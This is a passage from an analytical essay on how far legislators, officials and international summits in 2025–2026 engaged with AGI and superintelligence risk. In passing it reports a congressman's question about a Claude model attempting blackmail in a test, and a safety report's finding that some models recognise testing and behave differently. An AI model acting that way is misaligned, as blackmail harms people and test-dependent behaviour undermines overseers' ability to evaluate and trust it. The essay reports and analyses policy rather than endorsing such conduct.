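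The plan is less consistent on jobs. In the introduction, the signatories promise that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". A few pages later, they ask the Labor Department to fund rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. They also propose a research hub that would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels", but they don't describe any of the levels. If the hub planned for one in which AI does most expert work, it would be doing what the labor ministry in the earlier example did in its annex.

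The published plan leaves out powerful AI. It does not address when such systems might arrive or specify any development that would make the government reconsider its goal of "global AI dominance". This omission is weaker evidence about the signatories' beliefs than about official policy, because an official who privately expected AGI could have written the sections on testing and interpretability as they stand.

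### The reaction to GPT-5

Officials stated their beliefs more clearly the next month. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, and many users found it less of an advance than they had expected. Two days later Sacks wrote on X that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong. He said they required one leading model to improve itself so quickly that it left the others behind and became superintelligent, but the best models from several companies were performing at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had now effectively disproved.

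Sacks's post comes closer to considered rejection than anything Vance or Bouverot said, because he gave an argument. But his argument only counts against a single company pulling far ahead, not against several companies reaching powerful AI at about the same time. Some of the people he was criticizing would consider that more dangerous, because close competitors have less room to slow down.

One product launch was not enough evidence for Krishnan's conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks a little over two hours long, which was in line with the rapid growth of the preceding years. Models have improved a great deal since, and his conclusion now looks premature.

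### Buchanan, Beall and the argument from inaction

By contrast, Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden's White House on AI, said in March that he expected AI capable of most human cognitive work within a few years, quite possibly during Trump's term. He was speaking on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, in an episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming".

Commenters on *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a forum post linking to the interview, disputed its title. One replied that a government that really knew this would have moved at once to nationalize or ban the technology. In this commenter's view, even officials who dismissed an AI takeover should have been alarmed, because the companies were openly saying that they would upend the balance of power. The commenter was very skeptical that AGI was near, but thought that even a 10 percent chance of superintelligence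 by 2028 justified decisive action. Another pointed out that Buchanan was describing an administration that had already left office, and that its successor was deliberately breaking with it. A third thought "the government" was too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated, although some teams inside it surely did.

The argument from inaction assumes that officials who believed in AGI would have taken drastic measures. They may instead have believed in it but had no proposal they could get adopted, which is the situation Kingdon's theory describes. Biden's government did restrict exports of advanced chips to China from 2022 onward, and Buchanan defended those controls in the interview. It did far less to prepare for AI's effects on employment. "Acknowledged without effect" is therefore a fair description of domestic policy but a poor one of national security policy.

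Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, offered another explanation in a May speech, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025). He said many people in Washington were unaware of AGI or discounted it, partly because people worried about AGI had once thought it dangerous to tell them. But he also said that many of those he spoke to, including members of Congress and officials from both administrations, were "throwing their hands up" and saying it was too late to stop the race. Officials who felt helpless would leave much the same public record as officials who were unconvinced.

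All this is weak evidence of what serving officials believed. Buchanan spoke after leaving office, and Beall was reporting private conversations in a speech urging the government to act.

### The House hearing of June 2025

Better evidence came on June 25, when a House committee that monitors competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Beall testified, along with the defense strategist Thomas Mahnken and Jack Clark, head of policy at the AI company Anthropic. Clark said it might be possible to build AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027.

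Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* records what the members said. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives a longer account based on the video.

| Member | What they said or asked |
|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat, Illinois) | He was drafting an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with laws that apply to humans |
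| Jill Tokuda (Democrat, Hawaii) | Could a country, including the United States, lose control of its AI and create an independent superintelligent actor? |
| Seth Moulton (Democrat, Massachusetts) | The world needs something like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI |
| Ritchie Torres (Democrat, New York) | The first country to reach superintelligence will set the rules for the rest of the world |
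| Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) | What strategic surprises might follow once AI systems do their own research and development? |
| Neal Dunn (Republican, Florida) | Should people worry that Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail in a test? |
| Dusty Johnson (Republican, South Dakota) | The testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members" |

Members of both parties raised the subject without ridicule, and two of them proposed remedies. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Blumenthal had said much the same as these members in the Senate nine months earlier, so Transformer's writer went too far in saying that such awareness would have been "unthinkable just months ago".

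Mowshowitz was less impressed, writing that most of the hearing consisted of rehearsed rhetoric about beating China. Tokuda asked her question about superintelligence last and left no time for an answer. When Dunn asked what mistakes Congress might make in a world with AGI, Mahnken named weak export controls and overregulation. Some legislators at the hearing sounded more alarmed than Anthropic's Clark did, and Mowshowitz criticized him for repeatedly playing down what his company knew. When a member asked about automation, Clark talked about helping workers adjust, although Anthropic's chief executive had predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

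The hearing discussed powerful AI, so the claim that mainstream policy discussion excludes the subject is wrong in this case. But the committee holding the hearing has no power to write legislation. Meanwhile, leaders in Congress were backing a provision to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. A few days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opponents of the provision had mostly defended child safety and states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on AGI.

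### Von der Leyen and the scientists

The most prominent dispute in Europe was about Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who seemed too sure that powerful AI was coming. In May, she told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026.

A request for the Commission's evidence turned up little beyond its staff's general knowledge and public statements by the heads of AI companies, including Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In November, dozens of scientists and other academics asked von der Leyen to retract the remark. They argued that she had damaged the Commission's credibility by repeating marketing claims from people with a financial interest in them.

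The scientists had a good case about the sourcing, because a forecast that precise should rest on more than the word of people selling the product. "Human reasoning" is also too vague to check. But a poorly sourced forecast can still be true, and the Commission could have cited independent researchers who also expected rapid progress. The scientists gave reasons for rejecting the forecast rather than simply dismissing it.

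Von der Leyen is one of the most powerful officials in Europe, but her remark had little visible effect on policy. She used it to show how quickly circumstances change and why the next seven-year budget should be flexible, a point she could have made equally well with a pandemic or a war. If the Commission had expected AI to reason like a person within a year, the budget debate should have covered the likely effects on employment and tax revenue.

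### October's statement and the safety report's update

On October 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

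The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023. None of them signed the 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, a goal some of them had announced. The best-known political figures who signed had already left government. They could discuss superintelligence publicly at little risk to their careers, while a serving official would have had to explain the signature to a president or prime minister who had not endorsed a ban.

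A week earlier, Bengio and his colleagues had published the first update to the International AI Safety Report, a short supplement on what had changed since January. It concentrated on measured progress in mathematics, coding and science and on the resulting risks. It also covered an early problem for controlling AI, which is that some models can tell when someone is testing them and behave differently as a result. Critics complained that the update left out superintelligence, and it did not describe what might happen if AI far surpassed people.

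The complaint therefore describes the update's scope fairly, and superintelligence counts as absent from it. The complaint is much weaker as evidence that the scientists were avoiding the subject, because the full January report had a section on loss of control and Bengio signed the call for a ban a week after the update. Still, a minister who read only the update would have learned that models were improving quickly, but not why Bengio wanted to stop some of that work.

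### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the defense act

Hawley and Blumenthal, the senators who had questioned the AI insiders in 2024, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act at the end of September. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest developers would reach. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

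The program would assess the chance of loss of control, among other dangers. Within about a year, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill calls for options, possibly including nationalization, in case superintelligence seems likely. Much of the bill would have no purpose if powerful AI were not a possibility, so the subject clearly shaped what its sponsors proposed. But Congress did not pass it in 2025.

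Congress did pass the defense act, which Trump signed in December. The act created a steering committee that must study the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what rival countries are doing, and draw up a strategy for how the Pentagon would adopt, govern and oversee such systems. These duties are much milder than those in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and place no obligation on AI companies. Even so, Congress wrote AGI into law five months after the White House left it out of the Action Plan, and it assigned the planning to an administration whose AI adviser thought the idea that AGI was imminent had been disproved.

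## 2026, how many legislators took powerful AI seriously

The defense act doesn't show how many of the members who voted for it had given AGI any thought. In 2026 several people tried to find out how many legislators in the US Congress and the British Parliament had done so. Most of these people wanted legislators to worry more about AI. Some counted quotations, while others counted public remarks, meetings or signatures.

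### A language model's reading of Congress

*What Washington Says About AGI*, by a forum writer called zroe1, describes the broadest attempt to measure legislators' views, which covered every sitting member of Congress and cost about $300. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read the results and scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China explained their views on AI.

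On the China scale, 0 meant that the member didn't mention China or thought it irrelevant to AI, 50 meant that China was one of several motives, and 100 meant that it was the only motive. For existential risk, zroe1 told GPT-4o to look for people who think AI endangers humanity and not just the United States. Otherwise, fear of Chinese AI would have raised the scores.

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, and zroe1 averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking a single answer. For example, if GPT-4o assigned a 60 percent chance to a score of 90 and a 40 percent chance to a score of 30, the member got 66. Averaging makes the scores steadier, but a member whose ambiguous statements split the probability between high and low scores may get the same score as one who is consistently lukewarm.

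Claude found no substantial quotation on AI from 151 of the 535 members, or 28 percent. Of the rest, zroe1 concluded that "roughly 20" took AGI seriously, and listed 21, or 4 percent of Congress: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. Awareness of AGI did not differ visibly by party, although the members most worried about existential risk were mostly Democrats. Three of the members most concerned about safety had some technical background. Bill Foster programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning in his seventies.

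Some names on the list are doubtful. zroe1 says that seven of the 21 cared mostly or only about beating China. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is listed with a quotation calling AI probably "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which doesn't show that he had AGI in mind. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is listed because he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky on a podcast in 2023. The full data file may contain better evidence for both, but the post gives no cutoff score for inclusion.

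The method also missed Ritchie Torres, who spoke about superintelligence at the June 2025 House hearing, and Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican. According to an article posted by Rep. Min's office, Crane asked at a roundtable in April 2026 whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Omissions like these could offset mistaken inclusions, so the total could be about right even if many of the names are wrong.

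One reader of the post asked how zroe1 had calibrated the scores, since language models have a poor record of rating things on a numerical scale. Zroe1 agreed that the scores were noisy but, having spot-checked some of them and compared many of the quotations with their sources, thought they contained much more signal than noise. Another reader, who had recently started working in politics, warned that members can say they are concerned about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Nobody has yet compared the scores with members' votes, and there have been few relevant votes so far.

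### Forty members, and how fast the number grew

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie gives a higher figure of 40 current members of Congress, or 7.5 percent, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. He credits a tracker run by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In a comment he put the number at 39 as of mid-2026, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, so the tracker either omits Sanders, an independent, or counts him as a Democrat. The group has an interest in the result. Its president of government affairs, Mark Beall, urged Congress to prepare for AGI at the June 2025 hearing.

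The tracker's total is nearly twice zroe1's, at least partly because the tracker counts legislators who discuss AGI, which is an easier test than taking it seriously. The hearing transcript published by US Congress (2025) shows how loose that test is. Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, described its rogue machines as a form of AGI, and defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. He then warned that China was trying to dominate AGI in order to surveil and suppress Americans. Within a few sentences, he had moved from loss of control to a danger that assumes the Chinese government can control AGI. Krishnamoorthi clearly belongs in the count, given his AGI Safety Act, but the tracker would probably also count a member who had given only the warning about China.

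Segerie adds that the number was "a handful" in early 2023 and has doubled roughly every 5.5 months. These figures are inconsistent. Going from five members to 40 takes three doublings, and from January 2023 to July 2026 is 42 months, so each doubling took 14 months on average. If the number had doubled every 5.5 months from five, it would have reached nearly 1,000, but Congress has only 535 members.

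The growth may have come late. Three doublings at Segerie's rate take 16.5 months, so the count would have had to stay at about five until February 2025 and then start doubling. The June 2025 hearing is some evidence for this, because at least four members spoke there directly about AGI, superintelligence or AI that does its own research, and most of them were probably new to the count.

But the count can't have been as low as five in early 2025 if the tracker applies its own description consistently. At least eight members still in office in 2026 had publicly discussed AGI or AI that escapes human control by September 2024:

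- Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, who warned in a 2007 speech that "engineered intelligence" might be a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons
- Lieu, who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023
- Crenshaw, on his podcast the same year
- Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, the four senators behind the May 2024 roadmap
- Richard Blumenthal, at his hearing that September

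| Starting point | Doublings needed to reach 40 by July 2026 | Average time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 members in January 2023 | 3 | 14 months |
| 1 member in January 2023 | 5.3 | 7.9 months |
| 8 members in September 2024 | 2.3 | 9.5 months |
| 5 members in February 2025 | 3 | 5.5 months |

Eight is a minimum, so the true doubling time since September 2024 is probably longer than 9.5 months. The 5.5-month figure does not fit the period since early 2023 well. It might describe a burst in 2025, or the tracker might use a narrower definition than Segerie's summary suggests. The figure is also a poor forecast, because at that rate every member of Congress would have discussed the subject by spring 2028. Segerie wishes the trend were as solid as METR's measurements of AI capabilities.

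The number has still grown a lot, in both parties. But most of the 40 have done little more than talk. Segerie puts their public remarks at the bottom two levels of his awareness scale and counts roughly three members at the top: Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, for their bill on testing advanced models, and Sanders. He says he may have forgotten someone.

Both counts predate September 2026. That month, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals amid fears that developers were losing control of their models. The tracker's total has probably risen since.

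### Congressional staff

Members of Congress depend on their staff to tell them what matters, and in 2025 many staffers knew little about powerful AI. The Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for mandatory safety rules, had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that it was "humbling and startling" how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Others had heard it, but never explained calmly and simply enough for them to consider it.

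He doesn't say how many. He was also appealing for money, with 30 days left before the group would have to close, and ignorance in Congress was a reason to donate. The 406 meetings involved far fewer than 406 people, because the group met most of the staff who handle AI about once a quarter. Still, these staff were responsible for following AI policy for their members, so if they hadn't heard the argument, their colleagues probably hadn't either.

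Green-Lowe acknowledges that a meeting proves little. He says congressional offices will give even unwelcome groups a meeting or two because refusing would cause more offense. He thinks his group got further than that, since senior staff came back for advice and three offices accepted its edits to their bills. None of those bills passed. He also found that most offices would support a bill only if they thought it could pass, and one of the most common questions in his meetings was what other groups thought of it. A staffer might therefore accept the full argument about catastrophic risk and still advise the member to wait.

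Staff still lacked expertise a year later. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, from June 2026, describes members and their staff as knowing too little about AI to regulate it well, and argues that Congress should build its own expertise so that it relies less on industry briefings and outside fellows. The article is about knowledge of AI in general, and a staffer who didn't know how a model is trained could still have heard of extinction risk by then.

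### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

In December 2024, the campaign group ControlAI began writing cold to British politicians. Its staff briefed those who agreed to meet on the risk of extinction from superintelligence and asked them to sign a statement. By February 2026, they had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and collected 112 signatures. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the approach, took this as proof that policy experts had been wrong to think the subject too extreme for politicians.

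The fullest evaluation is by a forum writer called lgonza and a co-author. By their figures, ControlAI had 125 signatures on May 5, 2026, with 93 from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff, who started with no parliamentary contacts, did the work. Roughly half of the politicians they briefed who were not already supporters went on to sign.

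The evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They took much of their data from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and recommended funding it. They disclose all this and ask for criticism.

Half is a high rate, but it applies only to politicians who agreed to a meeting about superintelligence. If half of some 160 meetings produced a signature, they account for about 80 of the 125. The rest presumably came from people who signed by email or before their briefing began, some of whom may not have needed persuading. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, but the evaluators credit these with only five to ten signatures.

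#### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's short *Campaign Statement* begins by reporting other people's views, noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for making extinction risk a global priority. It then says that specialized AI boosts growth and public services, while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

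Signing therefore commits a politician to less than the campaign's publicity might suggest. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away could sign honestly, and a Labour MP would only be asking a Labour government to keep its promise. But signing takes more courage than making a passing remark at a hearing, because the politician's name stays on a public list under a sentence about extinction. Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, is on that list.

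#### Comparison with other campaigns

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. That ranking depends largely on counting peers and members of devolved legislatures alongside MPs, who have far more say over legislation. Three of the eight can't be compared on MPs alone because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors, Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the anti-poverty charity Results UK counts members of parliamentary groups. For the other five, the evaluation's figures give the following rates.

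| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament | What the MPs did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 | Signed a motion for a climate law |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 1 year | 7.3 | 3–5 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | about 3 | Signed the statement |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
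| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | 0.5–2 | Signed letters against net zero policies |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | 3–5 | Joined a caucus |

On this measure ControlAI recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge, which had a similar number of staff. The comparison is slightly unfair to ControlAI, whose staff were also recruiting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The other two campaigns also had easier subjects. Polls showed 61 percent of the public in favor of an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed a climate law and adopted a net zero target. When ControlAI started, Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI's results are good for a new and strange-sounding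 cause, but they aren't exceptional by the standards of British campaigning.

The Big Ask is the most useful comparison for what might follow. Its supporters signed an early day motion, which requires almost nothing of an MP, but a climate bill was in the government's program 18 months after the launch and became law two years after that. About 64 percent of MPs had signed, compared with about 7 percent for ControlAI.

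#### A signature is not a priority

One critic made this objection when the total was 112. He counted 35 of the 650 MPs in the Commons among the signatories and searched online for what five of them, chosen at random, had said about AI. He found a speech on the dangers of superintelligence by one of the five, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. For the other four, he found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualized images and the climate effects of data centers. He doubted that any MP counted an AI takeover among their top five issues. He also noted that 33 MPs had recently signed a motion critical of AI, so a few dozen names might reflect a general dislike of the technology.

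Five MPs is a tiny sample, and a web search will miss private conversations with ministers. The critic's count of MPs is also hard to reconcile with the evaluation, which implies about 46 MPs three months later, when the total number of signatories had risen by only 13. Either nearly all the new signatories were MPs or one of the counts is wrong. But his main point holds up, because ControlAI's figures count the politicians who signed the statement and don't measure how they spend their time afterward.

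Priorities can differ even among the campaign's most active supporters. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean both serious investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. She called the risk from superintelligence existential but also complained that Britain was "being left behind" in AI development.

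Some signatories went further. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. The critic was unimpressed because the Lords have limited power and debate several subjects every sitting day. The Commons amendment of March 18 was more substantial. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with ControlAI's advice as an addition to a government cybersecurity bill. It would let ministers order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale failure of critical infrastructure. It would also require them to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

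Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, about a quarter as many as had signed the statement by May. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment at that point. In September more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, a much stronger demand than the statement's. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government declined. The evaluation suggests that ministers were hearing from industry and its allies instead. In 2025 and the last months of 2024, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with them, and about one with ControlAI.

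ControlAI has since used the method in other countries. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, ControlAI advertises briefings for "over 100" members of Congress and staff. According to the evaluation, only 18 of those it had met by the spring of 2026 were members, and the rest were staff. Briefing staff may have been more useful, if Green-Lowe is right about how little they knew.

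### Awareness, belief and action

By the middle of 2026, about 7 percent of the US Congress had discussed AGI or loss of control on record, and about 7 percent of the House of Commons had signed a statement about superintelligence. The similarity is a coincidence, since the two tests are so different. Both figures contradict the simplest form of the exclusion claim, that nobody in these legislatures will mention the subject. But they are low enough that a typical legislator could have gone through the year without mentioning it.

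The 151 members of Congress without a quotation very likely include some who had never considered AGI, some who were worried and kept quiet, and some whose remarks Claude failed to find, so their silence is weak evidence of ignorance. Accounts from briefings are better evidence, although they come from advocates. Green-Lowe and ControlAI both report meeting people who had not heard the argument. ControlAI also succeeded with about half of the unconverted politicians it briefed, which is hard to explain if most of them had already considered and rejected the subject. This favors Segerie's view, that the conversation has not happened, over Ball's view that policymakers have heard of AGI and dismiss it. However, Ball was describing international policy circles, and people who have dismissed a subject are less likely to accept a meeting about it.

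The number of legislators involved falls sharply when action demands more of them. In Congress, about 40 members have discussed powerful AI, but perhaps three push it hard. In the Commons, there were about 46 signatures but only 11 co-sponsors. Some drop is normal because most legislators sponsor bills on only a few subjects. Three senators can also have outsized influence if one of them chairs a subcommittee and can call hearings, as Blumenthal did in 2024.

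These counts, like the awareness scales, have no category for legislators who considered the argument and rejected it. ControlAI is well placed to fill this gap, because about half of the unconverted politicians it briefed did not sign after hearing the argument in person. If they gave good reasons, many legislators may be closer to considered rejection than to exclusion. If they mostly said that the subject sounded like science fiction, or that they agreed but could not risk saying so, the exclusion claim would be stronger than it appears from the signatures.

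## 2026, what international meetings discussed and left out

Most legislators leave no record on powerful AI, so counting them involves a lot of guesswork. International meetings are easier to check, because organizers publish programs and governments sign declarations. In 2026 the programs and declarations often didn't match. The heads of AI companies told delegates that AGI might be a few years away, and the delegates then agreed on texts that left AGI out.

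### Davos and the risk survey

The World Economic Forum held a session called "The Day After AGI" at its annual meeting in Davos in January. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, interviewed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. She said the title was perhaps "slightly getting ahead of ourselves" and began by asking when AGI would arrive.

A year earlier, Amodei had predicted a model by 2026 or 2027 that could do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. He now said that prediction would not be far off. He expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help build their successors, which would speed up each round of development. Some of his engineers had already stopped writing code themselves, and he thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. He conceded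 that AI can't speed up every step, because people still have to manufacture chips and wait for training to finish. The process could therefore take a few years, but he found it very hard to see it taking longer.

Hassabis kept to his earlier estimate of a 50 percent chance that a system with all human cognitive capabilities would exist by the end of the decade. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, whereas a prediction in chemistry may need a laboratory test. He also thought coming up with a new question or theory was much harder for AI than solving an existing problem.

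Beddoes also asked whether humanity would get through this period "without destroying ourselves". Amodei said people could address that risk if they worked together, but that it would be greater if companies raced ahead without guardrails. The Forum therefore treated the subject as respectable. It also runs a council on AGI, led by Benjamin Larsen, one of its AI safety staff. Yoshua Bengio and Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, co-chair the council, and its members are publishing short briefing papers on subjects such as control of AI agents and the labor market.

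James Landay and Vanessa Parli of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), who both took part, came away with a different impression of the week. Their *What Davos Said About AI This Year* (2026) describes executives who wanted AI to "deliver actual returns now" and officials who wanted "sovereign AI", meaning more national control over the technology. President Trump's comments about Greenland had made people wonder how far they could rely on American suppliers. Landay heard much less about replacing workers than about helping them do more, but he also heard an executive at a large technology company say that he had to add about $40 billion in business over three to five years without adding staff.

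Their account does not mention AGI. A popular session on the subject is compatible with that, because a conference can give two chief executives an hour on stage and spend the rest of the week on topics such as loan processing. The session is good evidence that AGI was discussed at Davos. Because both speakers were building the technology, it is weak evidence that any minister took the subject back to their government.

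The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published shortly before the meeting, surveyed a wider group of experts. Respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. Amodei's forecast falls inside the two-year period. Either the respondents didn't believe forecasts like his, or they expected the harm to come well after the technology. The category is too broad to show which harms they had in mind, because someone worried about job losses and someone worried about extinction would both choose it.

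### The Delhi summit

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi in February, following those in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. More than 20 heads of state attended, and the organizers opened the event to 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

Company heads again gave short timelines. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that Sam Altman thought the world might be "a couple of years away" from early forms of superintelligence. He suggested an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis said AGI could arrive within five years.

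None of this reached the declaration that governments endorsed at the AI Impact Summit (2026). The published list of endorsers has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. It includes China, Russia, Iran, Ukraine and the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris. The declaration covers access to computing, economic growth, science, skills and energy use. It does not mention AGI, frontier AI (the most capable models) or loss of control, and the words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear. On these subjects, the signatories noted only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

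The declaration left out powerful AI, but as in Paris, it left out present harms as well as extreme ones. The signatories mentioned retraining workers but not the possibility that AI might put them out of work, and they wrote nothing about bias or surveillance. Both Russia and Ukraine endorsed the declaration, so it is also a poor guide to what either believes. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, and most of the initiatives in the text are explicitly voluntary.

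The companies' own promises had weakened too. In Seoul in 2024, they promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy models if they could not keep the risks below those levels. In Delhi, they agreed to share anonymized data about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The change matters less than it might because several companies that signed in Seoul never published the safety frameworks they had promised. The usage data could also be helpful, since according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, the companies are supposed to generate evidence about jobs, skills and productivity. A labor ministry would need that evidence to notice that AI was starting to do analysts' work.

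Side sessions still addressed safety. Bengio presented the new International AI Safety Report, and several panels covered how to test models that were too capable for the existing tests. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argued that the summits had become too crowded to make tangible progress on governance and that solutions would come from smaller expert or regional meetings. If so, the declarations understate how much attention safety gets, though ministers who attend only the plenary would still miss these discussions.

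#### Were the delegates in denial?

Dean Ball attended the summit and thought that delegates had not overlooked powerful AI but were refusing to consider it. In *The Moving and the Still*, he writes that the subject is "not part of polite global conversation" and that most people who take it seriously now discuss it in private. He kept hearing three claims that people treated as axioms:

- The winners of the AI race will be those who spread small, cheaper models the fastest.
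- Small models are rapidly catching up with the largest ones.
- Progress at the frontier is beginning to plateau.

Ball presents these as symptoms of denial, but the third is a reason for setting powerful AI aside. A delegate who made that claim after looking at the evidence would have considered powerful AI and rejected it. Ball complains that people repeated the claim without looking at the evidence. He may be right, because the claim was easy to check and has not held up. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in June that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months.

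The first claim is about who will make money from AI and has no bearing on whether anyone can control it. The second could be true without supporting the conclusion, because small models can match last year's best models while this year's best pull ahead.

Ball's evidence is his own conversations. He had come to Delhi with a report he wrote with Anton Leicht urging other countries to plan for superintelligence, so he was bound to notice resistance. But he had little to gain from reporting that his audience already knew the argument, and his account is some evidence against Segerie's view that ignorance is the main problem in international forums. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met there did not know that serious people worry about extinction. If that is roughly right, up to two-thirds did know, and many of them could be the deniers Ball describes.

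### The G7

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie writes that child safety was the G7's main priority among AI risks, and that the ministers' declaration named cyberattacks and weapons but not loss of control.

The declaration, which the G7 digital ministers agreed in Paris on May 29, mostly supports the second claim. The ministers recognized that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks and for developing "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They did not mention nuclear weapons, which Segerie's shorthand includes. The declaration does not mention loss of control. It does acknowledge that AI systems may introduce risks through "design flaws", which could arguably include a system's resistance to correction, but only readers who already knew of that problem would recognize it in the phrase. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase, "unintended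 issues of control", was much clearer.

The ministers called this part of the text "Promoting Secure AI" and did not use the word "safety" in it. But the British government's web page for the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) lists "AI safety" as its first subject. British officials were still using the term for an international audience more than a year after removing it from their own institute's name.

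Segerie's first claim fits the ministers less well than the leaders. The ministers listed secure AI first among their priorities and the protection of minors online fourth. At their summit in Evian in June, the leaders adopted nine statements, including one on children's safety online and none devoted to AI in general.

The leaders discussed advanced AI in a working session with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies, the first such session at a G7 summit. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that they talked about access to the best models, cyberterrorism and national security. Access had become urgent because a few days earlier the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models.

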